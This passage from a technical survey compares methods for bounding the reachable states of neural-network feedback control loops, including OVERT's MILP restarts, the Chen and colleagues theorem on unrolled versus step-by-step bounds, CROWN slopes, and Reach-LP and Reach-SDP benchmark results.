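OVERT sets the edges of its boxes from the MILP solver's dual bounds, so that stopping the search early doesn't leave out reachable states. While the solver minimizes a variable, it keeps the best solution found so far, whose value is at or above the true minimum, and a dual bound, below which it has proved that no solution exists. It stops when the two values are close enough. For the position p3 of the object on the line, whose true minimum is −2, it might stop with a trajectory that ends at −1.98 and a dual bound of −2.01. A box that began at −1.98 would leave out reachable states, so OVERT uses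 −2.01. For a maximum, it uses the dual bound above the true maximum. Sidrane and colleagues report that the two values are close enough in practice that this loses little precision. The solver computes the dual bound in floating-point arithmetic, so rounding errors could still make a box too small.

To enclose the sine at step 7, OVERT needs bounds on the possible angles at that step, but those angles are part of what the query is meant to determine. OVERT therefore computes preliminary sets first. It computes a one-step box for step 1, encloses the plant over that box, computes a one-step box for step 2, and continues until every step has its own enclosure. The unrolled query then uses all of these enclosures together.

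For the object slowed by drag, the relational bounds gave a speed in [0, 0.25] after one step, and over that interval a single secant exceeds v² by at most 0.016. If the preliminary set had been [−1, 1], the bare-range result, the secant would have exceeded v² by up to 1. A preliminary box only determines where the next bounds have to hold. The program still relates the speed after one step to the initial speed, whereas a restart would replace that relation with a box. But loose preliminary boxes loosen the bounds or force OVERT to use more segments.

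OVERT also uses the same boxes to compute the input ranges needed for the ReLU switches. It does this with a fast method based on how much each layer can amplify a change in its input.

### Restarts at steps chosen by hand

Each copy of the controller adds more switches to the query. The controller for the pendulum problem S1 has two layers of 25 ReLUs, so a single query over all 25 steps would contain 1,250 ReLUs. Sidrane and colleagues therefore divide the steps into intervals and restart the computation between them. OVERT takes a list of interval lengths as input, which for S1 is 10, 10 and 5.

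OVERT first computes one-step boxes for steps 1 to 9. It then runs an unrolled query from the initial set to step 10, bounding the plant over the initial set and those nine boxes, to get a tight box for step 10. It repeats this from step 10, with one-step boxes for steps 11 to 19 and an unrolled query to step 20. After four more one-step boxes, a five-step query gives the box for step 25. No query contains more than ten copies of the controller.

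Only three of the 25 sets come from unrolled queries. The other 22 are one-step boxes, which start from a tight set and get looser until the next query. The pendulum has to stay above its limit at every step, so the loose boxes must stay above it too. Each restart also discards the relation between angle and velocity, as the restart at step 2 did for the object on the line, so some excess carries over from one interval to the next.

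Sidrane and colleagues describe the idea as concretizing only when the set begins to grow too large, but in practice they chose the concretization steps in advance for each plant. They restarted more often when the plant or controller was more complicated, to keep the programs solvable. The table lists the schedules and the total times for computing reachable sets on a machine with 28 processor cores.

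| Problem | Plant | Units per hidden layer | Steps | Unrolled queries end at | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | pendulum | 25, 25 | 25 | 10, 20, 25 | 99 s |
| S2 | pendulum | 50, 50 | 25 | 10, 20, 25 | just under 12 min |
| T1 | TORA | 25, 25, 25 | 15 | 5, 10, 15 | 232 s |
| T2 | TORA | 50, 50, 50 | 15 | 5, 10, 15 | on the order of hours |
| T3 | TORA | 100, 100, 100 | 15 | 5, 10, 15 | over 18 h |
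| C1, C2, C3 | car | 100, 200 or 300 | 10 | 5, 10 | under 15 min each |
| ACC | cruise control | 3, 20, 20, 20 | 55 | 20, 40, 55 | under 15 min |

Sidrane, who also led the work on OVERT, and Tumova call this procedure "hand-tuned" and "ad-hoc" in a later paper. They write that the good intervals came from data gathered beforehand. The table does not include the time spent on that search. Anyone who applies OVERT to a new plant would have to repeat the search or use an algorithm that picks the schedule automatically, such as the one they propose.

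### Asking directly whether the unsafe set is reachable

A reachable set contains more information than a safety proof needs. OVERT can instead add the negated property to the unrolled program and check whether any solution exists, which Sidrane and colleagues call a feasibility problem. This is the bounded model checking query of the previous section, with bounds that enclose the plant in place of an exact or approximate model. OVERT solves the problem for each step in turn, from the first to the last, always unrolling from the initial set. It still needs the one-step boxes as domains for the plant's bounds, but it never restarts from them.

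Checking the property directly is usually easier for the solver than computing a reachable set. Suppose we ask whether the object on the line can be below −2.5 at step 3. The triangle relaxation already shows that p3 is at least −2, so the solver can answer without trying any switches. Computing the reachable set at step 3 also requires the range of the velocity, which the property does not involve. With the loose preliminary sets of the earlier example, the triangles alone give a lower limit of −8/3 for the velocity, and the solver has to branch until it reaches −2. A set computation has to find every extreme almost exactly, however far it is from the unsafe states, while the direct check can stop as soon as the relaxation excludes those states.

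Direct questions are also more precise because they don't enclose the reachable set in a box. If the unsafe set overlaps a corner of the box that the loop cannot reach, the box can't be used to prove safety, but a direct question can still do so.

If the solver finds no solution, the property holds for the original loop. Any solution it does find is a trajectory of the enclosed loop, which the original loop may not be able to follow. If simulating the original loop from the same initial state also violates the property, the counterexample is real. If not, the enclosure may be too loose, and the property remains undecided. Sidrane and colleagues expect the difference between the two loops to be negligible because the bounds are tight. That is plausible over a few steps, but small differences in a plant can grow over many steps.

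The OVERT paper also describes a version that restarts between direct questions, for horizons too long to unroll in one piece. After a restart, a counterexample begins at a state in the box that the loop may never reach, so false alarms are more likely. In the paper's experiments, the version without restarts was fast enough.

Reachable sets are useful for answering several questions about one loop, because each new question only requires comparing the sets with another region, whereas a direct query requires running the solver again.

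The car problems show this flexibility, although they were a weak test. The car has to enter a goal box within ten steps. OVERT's sets for C3 never touched the box, which proves that no trajectory reaches it in that time. The direct questions found counterexamples for all three car controllers, but every trajectory is a counterexample because none reaches the goal. The car starts almost 10 units from the goal at a speed of 1.5, and ten steps cover only 2 units of time. It would need an average speed of nearly 5 to arrive, so the failures reflect the short horizon more than the controllers.

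### Against a one-step tool and a general-purpose solver

Sidrane and colleagues compared both variants of OVERT with existing tools on the problems S1 and T1. NNV (Neural Network Verification tool) computes reachable sets one step at a time. They gave dReal, a general solver for nonlinear formulas over the real numbers, the same yes-or-no question as OVERT's direct variant. Every tool had 12 hours. In S1, the pendulum starts 1 to 1.2 radians from vertical and must stay above −0.2167 radians for 25 steps of 0.1 seconds each. In T1, the first state variable starts between 0.6 and 0.7 and must stay between −2 and 2 for 15 steps.

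| Problem | NNV (sets) | OVERT (sets) | dReal (direct) | OVERT (direct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 483 s, not proved | 99 s, proved | no answer in 12 h | 77 s, proved |
| T1 | no answer in 12 h | 232 s, proved | 12,655 s, proved | 79 s, proved |

On S1, NNV failed because its sets became too loose. For the first 20 steps, the sets' dimensions were up to three or four orders of magnitude larger than OVERT's. By the last five steps, the dimensions had grown to around a million, and numerical errors probably then made the sets collapse so that they no longer contained the true states. On T1, NNV was tracking nearly 2 million polytopes by step 8, because each unstable ReLU can split a set in two.

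The comparison supports unrolling, but it does not rank mature tools. NNV handled only continuous-time plants at the time, so Sidrane and colleagues added discrete-time support themselves. dReal is not a model checker, so they wrote a program to translate the unrolled problem into its input format. They did not split the initial set for NNV or OVERT, though smaller initial sets would have helped both. The four plants came from ARCH-COMP, a friendly competition for verification tools. Johnson et al. (2020), in *ARCH-COMP20 AINNCS*, reported competition results for OVERT, NNV and two other tools but declined to rank them, partly because the tools had run on different hardware.

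### What the restarts gained on each plant

Comparing OVERT with restarts to OVERT with a box after every step isolates the effect of unrolling, since both use the same bounds and solver. On the pendulum, one-step boxes were too loose to prove the property with either controller, while the schedule with queries at steps 10, 20 and 25 proved it with both. For S2, the one-step run took less than 4 minutes and the run with restarts took just under 12. Most of the difference came from the unrolled queries in the run with restarts, two of ten steps and one of five.

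Sidrane and Tumova later measured the gain on the car. They divided the total volume of the bounds over all ten steps by the total volume of boxes drawn around a million simulated states. For C1 the ratio was 37.7 with one-step boxes and 4.90 with OVERT's restarts, while the time rose from 10.3 to 400 seconds. For C2 the ratio fell from 37.9 to 5.29, and the time rose from 11.1 to 378 seconds. Volumes exaggerate the difference because the excesses in the four dimensions multiply. Measured by width, the one-step boxes for C1 were 88% too large and those with restarts 31% too large. The restarts still gave a clear improvement for C1, but took almost forty times as long.

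On TORA the gain was smaller, which Sidrane and colleagues attribute partly to the early restarts needed to keep the programs solvable. For T3, even these short queries took more than 18 hours in total. The direct question took less than 9 minutes on the same problem, although its last query contained all 15 steps and therefore 4,500 ReLUs, compared with at most 1,500 in any query for the reachable sets.

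The number of ReLUs per step and the length of the unrolled query don't fully explain these times, because C3 matches T3 in both and its sets took less than 15 minutes. Sidrane and colleagues point to the number of weights, about 20,500 in T3's controller and fewer than 2,000 in C3's. They also suspect that the wide layers make the optimizations over state variables especially hard. Network depth probably matters too, because errors in the neurons' ranges accumulate from layer to layer and leave more neurons unstable.

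*Polyhedral Enclosures* (Akinwande, Sidrane and colleagues, 2025) gives some later evidence for this. Using OVERT's method for finding the neurons' ranges, it counted 126 unstable neurons in a TORA problem with a controller the same size as T3's, but only 5 in a car problem whose controller had a single layer of 500 neurons.

For T3, much of the 18 hours probably went into precision that the property did not need, because its limits of −2 and 2 are far from where the cart starts. Akinwande and colleagues reran OVERT on their TORA problem, which has the same initial set, using only one-step boxes. These boxes were looser than the sets from unrolling, but they proved that all four state variables stay between −2 and 2 for 20 steps, in 984 seconds on a newer processor. The distance to the limits is also consistent with the speed of the direct question, since a solver can rule out distant unsafe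 states without exploring many switches.

Cruise control gained least from unrolling. In this problem a car follows another that is braking, and it must keep a distance of at least 10 plus 1.4 times its own speed for 55 steps. Even with long queries of 20, 20 and 15 steps, OVERT's bounds on the remaining margin were only modestly tighter than the one-step boxes, though the bounds on the two cars' velocities improved more. Sidrane and colleagues attribute the small gain to properties of the loop itself. One is that each step multiplies both cars' accelerations by 0.8 before adding new terms, so an excess in the acceleration shrinks by a fifth per step and leaves less for unrolling to remove. The friction terms, the only nonlinear part of the plant, are also very small, so they add little relaxation error.

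The cruise control problem also shows that state dimension alone does not determine running time. It has six variables and more than twice as many steps as S2, but took only 1.24 times as long.

Sidrane and colleagues suggest two ways to reduce the computation. One is to split the initial set into smaller boxes and solve for each in parallel, which gave tighter sets in preliminary trials. The other is to train the controller with a penalty on large weights, which makes many weights zero and simplifies the program's constraints. A retrained controller of the same shape as T1's was significantly faster to verify, but they had not studied how the penalty affects the controller's performance.

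### Longer horizons and faster tools

With restarts, OVERT can also cover horizons much longer than the ten steps of the car benchmark. Akinwande and colleagues ran it on a 50-step version, which gives the car time to arrive, using five unrolled queries of ten steps each. OVERT took 16,348 seconds, about four and a half hours, to prove that the car reaches its goal. This is better evidence for the value of restarts than the original car problems, because here the property is true and the horizon is long enough to test it.

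OVERT exceeded a three-hour limit with just three unrolled steps on a model of an aircraft's attitude with six state variables, in which products of variables add many nonlinear functions to every step. The released code may be slower still for some users, because *OVERTVerify.jl*, the package from the Stanford laboratory behind the method (sisl), uses the free solver GLPK by default. Sidrane and colleagues ran their experiments with the commercial solver Gurobi, which tends to perform better.

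Faster tools now exist. Akinwande and colleagues introduced OvertPoly in the same 2025 paper. It encloses the plant's functions of several variables directly and needed about 3,941 seconds for the 50-step car. Its final box was about 60% larger than OVERT's, so OVERT was still more precise. CLIPPER, a branch-and-bound method that runs on graphics processors, proved the same property in 79 seconds. In their 2026 paper, Akinwande and colleagues also report that CLIPPER took 0.5 seconds for cruise control, where OVERT took 111, and 0.7 seconds for TORA, where OVERT took 984. OVERT could attempt only 4 of the 12 problems in that comparison, mainly because its MILP requires a ReLU controller.

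## When bounding the whole horizon at once is provably tighter

On every plant where Sidrane and colleagues compared the two, OVERT's unrolled queries gave tighter sets than its one-step boxes. Chen and colleagues found a case where unrolling gave looser bounds. They built a ReLU network that imitates one time step of a Rayleigh-Duffing oscillator, a nonlinear system with two state variables, and bounded its states with two versions of linear bound propagation. Unrolling gave tighter boxes than going step by step with backward propagation, the version that CROWN uses, but looser boxes with forward propagation, where the difference was visible after only two steps. They then proved that a large class of methods can never lose precision by unrolling.

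### One procedure, two schemes

Chen and colleagues call any procedure that bounds a network's output a propagator. Given a set X of inputs and a network f, it returns a set P(X; f) that contains f(x) for every x in X. Here f is one whole step of the closed loop, plant included. The same propagator can serve two schemes. The recursive scheme, which is the one-step method, uses each bound as the next set of inputs:

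B(0) = X0, B(t+1) = P(B(t); f)

The one-shot scheme poses an unrolled query for each step. It bounds f^t, a chain of t copies of f, directly over the initial set:

B(t) = P(X0; f^t)

If disturbances act on the loop, both schemes treat them as additional inputs, and the chain has a separate disturbance for each copy.

### Why forward propagation can lose

Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, define both directions of linear bound propagation for arbitrary computational graphs. Forward propagation works from input to output and bounds every number in the network with an upper and a lower line in terms of the input. Later layers use only these lines. To bound a sum from above, they take the upper line of each term with a positive weight and the lower line of each term with a negative weight. Backward propagation instead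 first computes the total weight with which a neuron affects the output, then picks a line for that neuron.

Combining a neuron's weights before relaxing it can tighten the bound when the neuron affects the output along two routes with opposite signs. Xu and colleagues work through a small network with two hidden layers, using 0 as the lower line for every unstable ReLU. Plain interval arithmetic bounds its output by [−56, 32], and forward propagation by [−56, 24.29]. In the lower bound, one first-layer neuron has a weight of −3.5 along one route and +2 along the other. Backward propagation adds these to get −1.5 before it relaxes the neuron, which raises the lower bound to −42. Forward propagation has already replaced the neuron with an upper and a lower line, so the weights cannot cancel.

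Restarting the propagation between steps can give tighter bounds than carrying the lines through. Suppose the first of two steps computes x1 = max(x0, 0) for x0 between −1 and 1. The second computes h = 2·x1 and k = x1 in one layer and returns x2 = h − k in the next, so x2 equals x1 and lies in [0, 1]. Forward propagation bounds x1 between the lines 0 and (x0 + 1)/2. If it carries these lines through the second step, its bounds allow h to be x0 + 1 while k is 0, and h to be 0 while k is (x0 + 1)/2, so the bound on x2 is [−1, 2].

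If the method instead concretizes x1 to the box [0, 1] and restarts with x1 as the input, h is exactly 2·x1 and k is exactly x1. Their difference is x1, so the bound is [0, 1]. The box loses nothing in this example, and it lets the second step use one exact variable instead of two lines. Backward propagation gets [0, 1] without the restart because it subtracts the weights 2 and 1 first. Chen and colleagues do not trace the loss in their oscillator network to a particular neuron, but this mechanism is a likely cause.

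### Constraints that stay within one layer

Many other bounding methods amount to solving an optimization problem over all the numbers in the network at once. Write z(k) for the number or vector that node k of the graph computes, and z(L) for the output:

minimize J(z(L)) subject to (inputs of z(k), z(k)) ∈ S(k) for every computed node k, and the network's inputs in their given sets

J is the quantity to bound, such as one state variable. S(k) is the method's description of the operation at node k. For a ReLU, it may be the exact form with a binary switch, the triangle relaxation, or a pair of linear bounds.

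Chen and colleagues call the constraints separable if the helper variables in each S(k) are independent of those in every other. The exact ReLU form is separable because its only helper variable is the switch, which belongs to a single neuron, and the triangle is separable because it has no helper variables. When the constraints are separable, variables of different layers affect each other only through the values that one layer passes to the next. A separable verifier is one that solves, explicitly or implicitly, a problem of this form with separable constraints.

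Besides MILPs and linear programs with triangles, the definition covers every exact verifier for ReLU networks, because each computes the same optimum as the MILP. Some faster methods solve the dual of the triangle program, a second optimization problem whose solutions bound the triangle program's optimum. These methods are also separable, because the two problems have the same optimum under mild conditions, as Salman and colleagues proved. OVERT's programs fit the definition too, since each of its piecewise-linear bounds has its own helper variables.

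Backward propagation never calls a solver, so it is less obvious that it belongs in the class. Lyu, Ko and colleagues (2019) proved in *Fastened CROWN* that the closed formula it uses gives the exact optimum of a linear program under three conditions. The program must describe each neuron by exactly one upper and one lower line, it must use the same lines as CROWN, and both methods must keep each neuron's lines the same whichever neuron they are bounding. Lyu and colleagues call the last condition self-consistency, and they observed cases where the two results differed without it.

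Chen and colleagues could not find such an optimization problem behind forward propagation, so their theorem does not apply to it. The theorem also does not apply to semidefinite programs with constraints that couple several layers.

### The proof

The proof compares an unrolled query over T steps with a two-stage run that concretizes the state x(k) at some intermediate step k. The box around x(k) has N faces, two for each state variable. Face j gives the constraint c(j)·x ≥ m(j), where c(j) is a fixed direction and m(j) is the smallest value of c(j)·x(k) that the constraints of the first k steps allow. The second stage minimizes some quantity c·x(T) over all starting points in the box.

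The two stages can be written as a single program. A point x(k) is on the permitted side of face j exactly when some run of the first k steps satisfies the constraints and reaches a state y(j) with c(j)·x(k) ≥ c(j)·y(j). One such run is the minimizer that determined m(j). The scheme with the box therefore solves this problem:

minimize c·x(T) subject to

- for each face j, some run of the first k steps ends at a state y(j) with c(j)·x(k) ≥ c(j)·y(j)
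- the states from x(k) to x(T) satisfy the constraints of the remaining steps

The unrolled query minimizes the same quantity, but a single run must satisfy the constraints of all T steps. Take any such run and copy its first k steps N times, once for each face. Every copy ends at x(k), so each inequality holds with equality, and the copies and the remaining steps form a feasible point of the program with the box, with the same value of c·x(T). The minimum of the program with the box is therefore no higher than that of the unrolled query, so its lower bound is no tighter. The same argument with the sign reversed covers upper bounds. The proof can cut the constraints at x(k) and copy the first part, including its helper variables, because of separability.

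In the earlier example of the object on the line, the restart at step 2 produced a box with an unreachable corner, p2 = −1 and v2 = −2. The start p0 = −1 reaches the face p2 = −1, and the start p0 = 1 reaches the face v2 = −2. The copies allow each face to come from a different run, so the box includes the corner.

Repeating the argument for each intermediate state gives the theorem of Chen and colleagues that, with a separable propagator, the one-shot scheme bounds each reachable set more tightly than the recursive scheme. The proof shows only that the one-shot set lies inside the recursive one, so the two may be equal.

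The proof also suggests that using sets with more faces could narrow the gap without unrolling. Each additional face requires another run, which gives another bound that the corner points must satisfy. Chen and colleagues repeated the oscillator experiment with a linear-program propagator, first with boxes and then with eight-sided polygons, and the gap between the two schemes shrank.

For the object on the line, adding one pair of faces that bound p + v makes the one-step method's bound on p3 exact. The first step then shows that p1 + v1 is in [−1, 0], which excludes the unreachable state with p1 = 1 and v1 = 0. Two more one-step computations give [−2, 0] for p3. The good direction is easy to guess here because p + v is the next position. Chen and colleagues consider finding good directions for systems with many state variables an open challenge.

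### The same constraints in both schemes

The lemma assumes that both schemes use the same list of constraints S(k). In practice the constraints depend on the range [l, u] of each neuron's input, and the two schemes may compute different ranges.

The two earlier runs that bounded the object's velocity at step 3 used different ranges for the third ReLU's input, and therefore different constraints. So the run with a restart could give a tighter bound than the fully unrolled query with triangles without violating the theorem.

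One way to meet the assumption is to compute the ranges once and use them in both schemes. CLIPPER's unrolled queries come close to this. According to Akinwande and colleagues, CLIPPER computes one-step sets in a single pass, and these sets determine the domains on which the query relaxes the plant and the controller over the whole horizon.

In their linear-program experiments, Chen and colleagues used the verifier itself to compute the ranges inductively. If the unrolled scheme bounds each neuron this way over all earlier steps, its ranges are at least as narrow as the one-step scheme's. A triangle over a narrower range lies inside the triangle over a wider one, so the unrolled bound is still guaranteed to be at least as tight.

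With the pair of lines, a narrower input range can give a looser bound. For an unstable ReLU, CROWN sets the slope α of the lower line to 1 if u is larger than |l| and to 0 otherwise, so narrowing the range can change the slope. Suppose that a neuron's input is in [−2, 1] according to the one-step run and in [−0.9, 1] according to the unrolled query, and that the output is minus the neuron's value. The one-step run uses slope 0 and gives an upper bound of 0, which is exact, while the unrolled query uses slope 1 and gives 0.9. The theorem holds for fixed lines but does not cover a rule that picks new ones when the range changes.

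### How the slope changes an unrolled bound

Even if both schemes use the same slope α, its value strongly affects the upper bound on p3. Here p3 = p0 − 2·a0 − a1, and both ReLU outputs have the lower line αp0. The unrolled query therefore gives p3 ≤ (1 − 3α)·p0, which is at most |1 − 3α| for p0 between −1 and 1.

The one-step method with the same slope first bounds v1 by α, because −αp0 is largest at p0 = −1. It then bounds p2 by 1 + α and v2 by 2α, which add up to give p3 ≤ 1 + 3α.

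| Slope α | Unrolled bound on p3 | One-step bound on p3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/3 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 |

The true maximum is 0. As the theorem requires, |1 − 3α| never exceeds 1 + 3α, and the two are equal at α = 0, where unrolling gains nothing. At α = 1 the unrolled bound is 2, while plain interval boxes, recomputed at every step, give 1. This does not contradict the theorem, which compares two schemes for the same method, because interval arithmetic and propagation with slope 1 are different methods. Xu and colleagues point out that slope 0 makes the relaxation provably tighter than intervals, but slope 1 has no such guarantee. A tool that switches from intervals to linear bounds when it starts unrolling could therefore end up with looser sets.

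CROWN's rule for choosing slopes makes the unrolled bound jump as the starting set grows. For starts in [−1, 1], the rule picks slope 0 and the bound is 1. For [−1, 1.1], it switches to slope 1 and the bound rises to 2. For [−1.2, 1.1], it returns to slope 0 and the bound falls to 1.1. The true maximum is 0 in all three cases. An unrolled graph has many layers, and *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) notes that poor slopes compound through the layers that follow.

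The successor method α-CROWN replaces the fixed rule with slopes that it improves by gradient steps. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026) writes the result as the maximum of the computed lower bound over all slopes in [0, 1]. Any slope in that range gives a sound bound, so the search can stop at any time, though each step requires another pass through the graph.

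If the two ReLUs in p3 have separate slopes α0 and α1, the upper bound on p3 is (1 − 2·α0 − α1)·p0, which is exact when 2·α0 + α1 = 1. The upper bound on the velocity v2 = −a0 − a1 is α0 + α1, which is exact only when both slopes are 0, so no single choice of lines is best for both p3 and v2. Lyu and colleagues therefore drop self-consistency in their own method and choose new lines for every quantity they bound.

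### What the experiments add

Chen and colleagues tested the theorem on a cart that balances a pole. In the first experiment, a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons approximates the closed loop of the cart and its optimization-based controller, sampled every 0.05 seconds. The results therefore hold for this network and not for the physical cart. The initial set is small, spanning 0.2 m in position, 0.2 m/s in velocity, 0.07 rad in angle and 0.2 rad/s in angular speed.

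With triangle relaxations and a linear-program solver, the one-shot scheme gave informative boxes for 30 steps, or 1.5 seconds, while the recursive boxes became very loose within 8 steps. Chen and colleagues plot the sets next to simulated trajectories but give no volumes, so the gain is clear but hard to quantify.

Bounding the first 8 steps took 161.3 seconds of solver time in one shot and 3.1 seconds recursively, a factor of 52. The eight unrolled queries contain 1 + 2 + … + 8 = 36 copies of the network, 4.5 times the 8 copies in the recursive run, so solver time grew much faster than the number of copies.

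The second experiment uses backward propagation on a model with separate parts for plant and controller. The plant is a linear model plus a small tanh network that corrects it, and the controller is a ReLU network with 100 hidden neurons. The one-shot boxes were again tighter, but computing three steps took 2.22 seconds, compared with 1.01 seconds for the step-by-step method. After three steps, both methods' bounds became too loose to be useful.

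Chen and colleagues attribute the short horizon to the weaker relaxation, but the disturbance probably contributed. It can shift every state variable by up to 0.05 in either direction at each step, so each step can add as much as 0.1 radians to the width of the angle's interval, which is initially only 0.05 radians. Some of the growth is therefore real, and no tighter method could remove it.

Backward propagation can reach much further on other loops. Rober and How (2024), in *Constraint-Aware Refinement for Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Loops*, ran fully unrolled CROWN queries on two examples without disturbances. For a double integrator, an object whose acceleration the controller sets directly, the queries proved safety for 30 steps in 29.42 seconds. For a ground robot that has to pass two round obstacles in 52 steps, they produced 40 sets in 390 seconds and then exhausted the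 machine's 32 GB of memory. Those 40 sets were as tight as the ones the one-step method gave after splitting the initial set into 648 pieces.

The gain from unrolling can also be small. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) compares CROWN with a faster method that cuts the propagation short between steps. Over 10 steps and 128 random initial sets, CROWN's bounds were only slightly tighter, an advantage the paper attributes to CROWN's joint propagation across time. The network in that test had random weights, so the result may not carry over to trained controllers.

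Removing a restart cannot loosen the bounds that follow if the constraints stay the same. But the theorem does not show which of two schedules gives tighter bounds unless one can be obtained from the other by removing restarts. Rober and How ran an OVERT-style schedule on the ground robot, with restarts at regular intervals. They proved the robot safe with intervals of 8 steps, but not with intervals of 6 or 7 steps or any longer interval they tried, up to 24.

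Longer intervals may have done worse for two reasons. Intervals of 8 and 10 put the tight sets at different steps, and the safety proof depends on having one where the robot passes close to an obstacle. A longer interval also gives the one-step boxes more steps to grow before the next query. Even the successful schedule had almost no margin, since it failed when Rober and How added 0.002 to the obstacles' radii of 2.2 and 1.6.

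## Linear and semidefinite programs that span several steps

A convex program minimizes a quantity over constraints whose solutions form a convex set, so the midpoint between any two solutions is also a solution. Solvers can find its optimum without searching through cases, so convex programs are a natural way to bound several steps at once. Reach-LP and Reach-SDP, the best-known convex methods for closed loops, both bound one step at a time, but small changes extend them to longer horizons.

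### Keeping the linear constraints of every step

Everett and colleagues designed Reach-LP for plants of the form x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t) + c, where u(t) is the controller's command. At each step, Reach-LP starts from a box of possible states, and CROWN bounds each command over that box by two linear functions of the state:

ℓ(x) ≤ u ≤ h(x)

To bound a state variable from above, Reach-LP uses h for every command that raises the variable and ℓ for every command that lowers it. This leaves a linear function of the current state. Its maximum over the box is its value at the centre plus, for each direction, half the box's width times the absolute value of the matching coefficient. The bounds on all state variables form the next box, and Reach-LP repeats the calculation from there.

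An unrolled version keeps the same constraints for all T steps in one linear program:

maximize one variable of x(T) subject to

- x(0) lies in the initial set
- ℓ(t, x(t)) ≤ u(t) ≤ h(t, x(t)) for every step t before T
- x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t) + c for every step t before T

The functions ℓ and h for step t still come from a preliminary box, but x(t) must now also follow from x(t−1). The program stays small because CROWN replaces the network with two linear functions per command. A double integrator has two state variables and one command, so five steps need 17 variables, however many neurons the controller has.

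A one-step method passes a fixed list of inequalities, such as the sides of a box, from each step to the next. By linear programming duality, the unrolled program is equivalent to passing on a single linear inequality at each step, optimized for the quantity being bounded. For the position of the object on the line at step 3, the useful inequality at step 2 bounds p + v. This direction had to be added to the one-step method as an extra pair of faces, but solving the unrolled program produces it automatically.

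Rober, Katz and colleagues (2022), in *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, measured the gain from keeping the constraints together, although they worked backwards in time. Their backprojection sets contain all states from which the controller steers the plant into a given target, such as an obstacle. If the initial set does not touch any of them, the plant cannot hit the obstacle within the steps covered. For a double integrator and five steps, they compared the area of the last computed set with that of a box around the true one:

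| Linear programs | Excess area | Time |
|---|---|---|
| One step at a time | 24.5 | 0.86 s |
| Constraints of all steps, in a single pass | 4.68 | 0.84 s |
| One step at a time, then refined with the constraints of all steps | 2.97 | 1.43 s |

An excess of 24.5 means the computed area is 25.5 times the true one. Keeping the constraints together cut the excess by a factor of five in about the same time, although the times were this close only after Rober and colleagues made their code solve many similar programs more efficiently. In their first version, the single pass took 2.24 seconds and the one-step method took 1.54.

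Dividing the region of possible starting states into 10,000 cells still left some error. The program only requires later states to lie in the computed boxes, and some states in those boxes do not lead to the target. The program can therefore connect a starting state to the target by a route that the real loop cannot take.

Unrolling also does not remove the problem caused by convexity. Rober and colleagues trained a controller to steer a robot around an obstacle. From some starting positions directly in front of the obstacle, the robot passes above it, and from others it passes below. Reach-LP's forward sets had to cover both routes and everything between them, including the obstacle, so they could not prove safety. An unrolled linear program would fail too, because if it admits a trajectory above the obstacle and one below, it also admits the trajectory halfway between them. The backward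 sets stayed close to the obstacle and never reached the initial set, so they proved the robot safe in 2 seconds. Splitting the initial set could also work, but the split would have to follow the controller's decision boundary almost exactly.

### Quadratic constraints and Reach-SDP

Hu, Fazlyab and colleagues (2020), in *Reach-SDP*, replaced the linear constraints with quadratic ones. For a ReLU y = max(x, 0), they use

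y ≥ x, y ≥ 0, y² = xy

These constraints describe the ReLU exactly, because y² = xy holds only if y is 0 or x. The equation replaces the binary switch in a MILP and is just as hard to handle directly, so Reach-SDP combines the constraints using the S-procedure.

Suppose x lies between −1 and 1, so that 1 − x² ≥ 0. Multiplying out the right-hand side confirms that

(x + 1)/2 − y = ¼·(1 − x²) + 1·(xy − y²) + ¼·(x − 2y + 1)²

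The first term on the right is never negative, the second is zero for a ReLU, and the third is a square, so y ≤ (x + 1)/2, which is the upper edge of the triangle relaxation. The proof consists of the weights ¼ and 1, chosen so that the remainder is nonnegative for all x and y, even those that violate the constraints.

A solver can search for such weights because the condition on them is convex. A quadratic expression in x and y corresponds to a symmetric matrix M, with one row each for x, y and the constant 1. The expression is never negative exactly when M is positive semidefinite, meaning zᵀMz ≥ 0 for every vector z. An optimization problem with conditions of this kind is a semidefinite program.

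Semidefinite programs can give tighter bounds than the triangle relaxation because they also account for products of different neurons. Let y1 = max(x1 + x2, 0) and y2 = max(x1 − x2, 0), with x1 and x2 between −1 and 1. The true maximum of y1 + y2 is 2, but relaxing each neuron with its own triangle gives a bound of 3. The quadratic constraints imply that y1² + y2² ≤ 2(x1² + x2²) ≤ 4, so y1 + y2 is at most √8, or about 2.83.

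For one step of a closed loop, Reach-SDP's vector z contains the state, the outputs of all neurons and the constant 1. The program looks for weights that satisfy

M_in(P) + M_mid(Q) + M_out(S) ⪯ 0

where ⪯ 0 means that zᵀMz ≤ 0 for every z. The matrix P holds the weights for the current set of states, and Q holds those for the neurons. S describes the new set. For any state in the current set, the first two terms contribute at least zero, so the third must contribute at most zero. Hu and colleagues construct M_out so that this places the next state inside the new set.

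The new set can be a polytope or an ellipsoid. For a polytope, the user fixes the directions of the faces, and one program per face moves that face as far inwards as possible. For an ellipsoid, a single program minimizes its volume. Hu and colleagues prefer ellipsoids when there are many state variables, because good face directions are hard to find.

They verified a double integrator over six steps using eight-sided polytopes, whose faces bound the position p, the velocity v, p + v and p − v. They used ellipsoids to verify a quadrotor with six state variables over ten steps of 0.1 seconds. In both cases, the set from one step became the input to the next program, so concretization error could still build up.

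### Partitioning against a tighter relaxation

Everett and colleagues compared the two one-step methods on a double integrator with a controller that has two layers of five ReLUs each. The error is again excess area, here relative to a box around sampled states. In the partitioned runs, they split the initial set into 16 cells and analysed each one separately.

| Method, five steps | Time | Error |
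|---|---|---|
| Network and plant bounded separately | 0.023 s | 654,556 |
| Reach-LP | 0.017 s | 1,590 |
| Reach-LP, 16 cells | 0.263 s | 34 |
| Reach-SDP | 42.57 s | 207 |
| Reach-SDP, 16 cells | 670.26 s | 12 |

The method in the first row uses CROWN to find a range for the command and then allows any command in that range to occur in any state. Its enormous error shows how much accuracy depends on relating the command to the state.

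The paper's main claim is that partitioned Reach-LP is 5 times tighter than Reach-SDP and takes 150 times less time. In the table, the error is about 6 times smaller and the time 160 times shorter. But Reach-LP was the only one partitioned in this comparison. With the same 16 cells, Reach-SDP had about a third of Reach-LP's error and took some 2,500 times as long. The result mainly supports spending time on partitioning, at least with two state variables, where 16 cells already make a fine grid.

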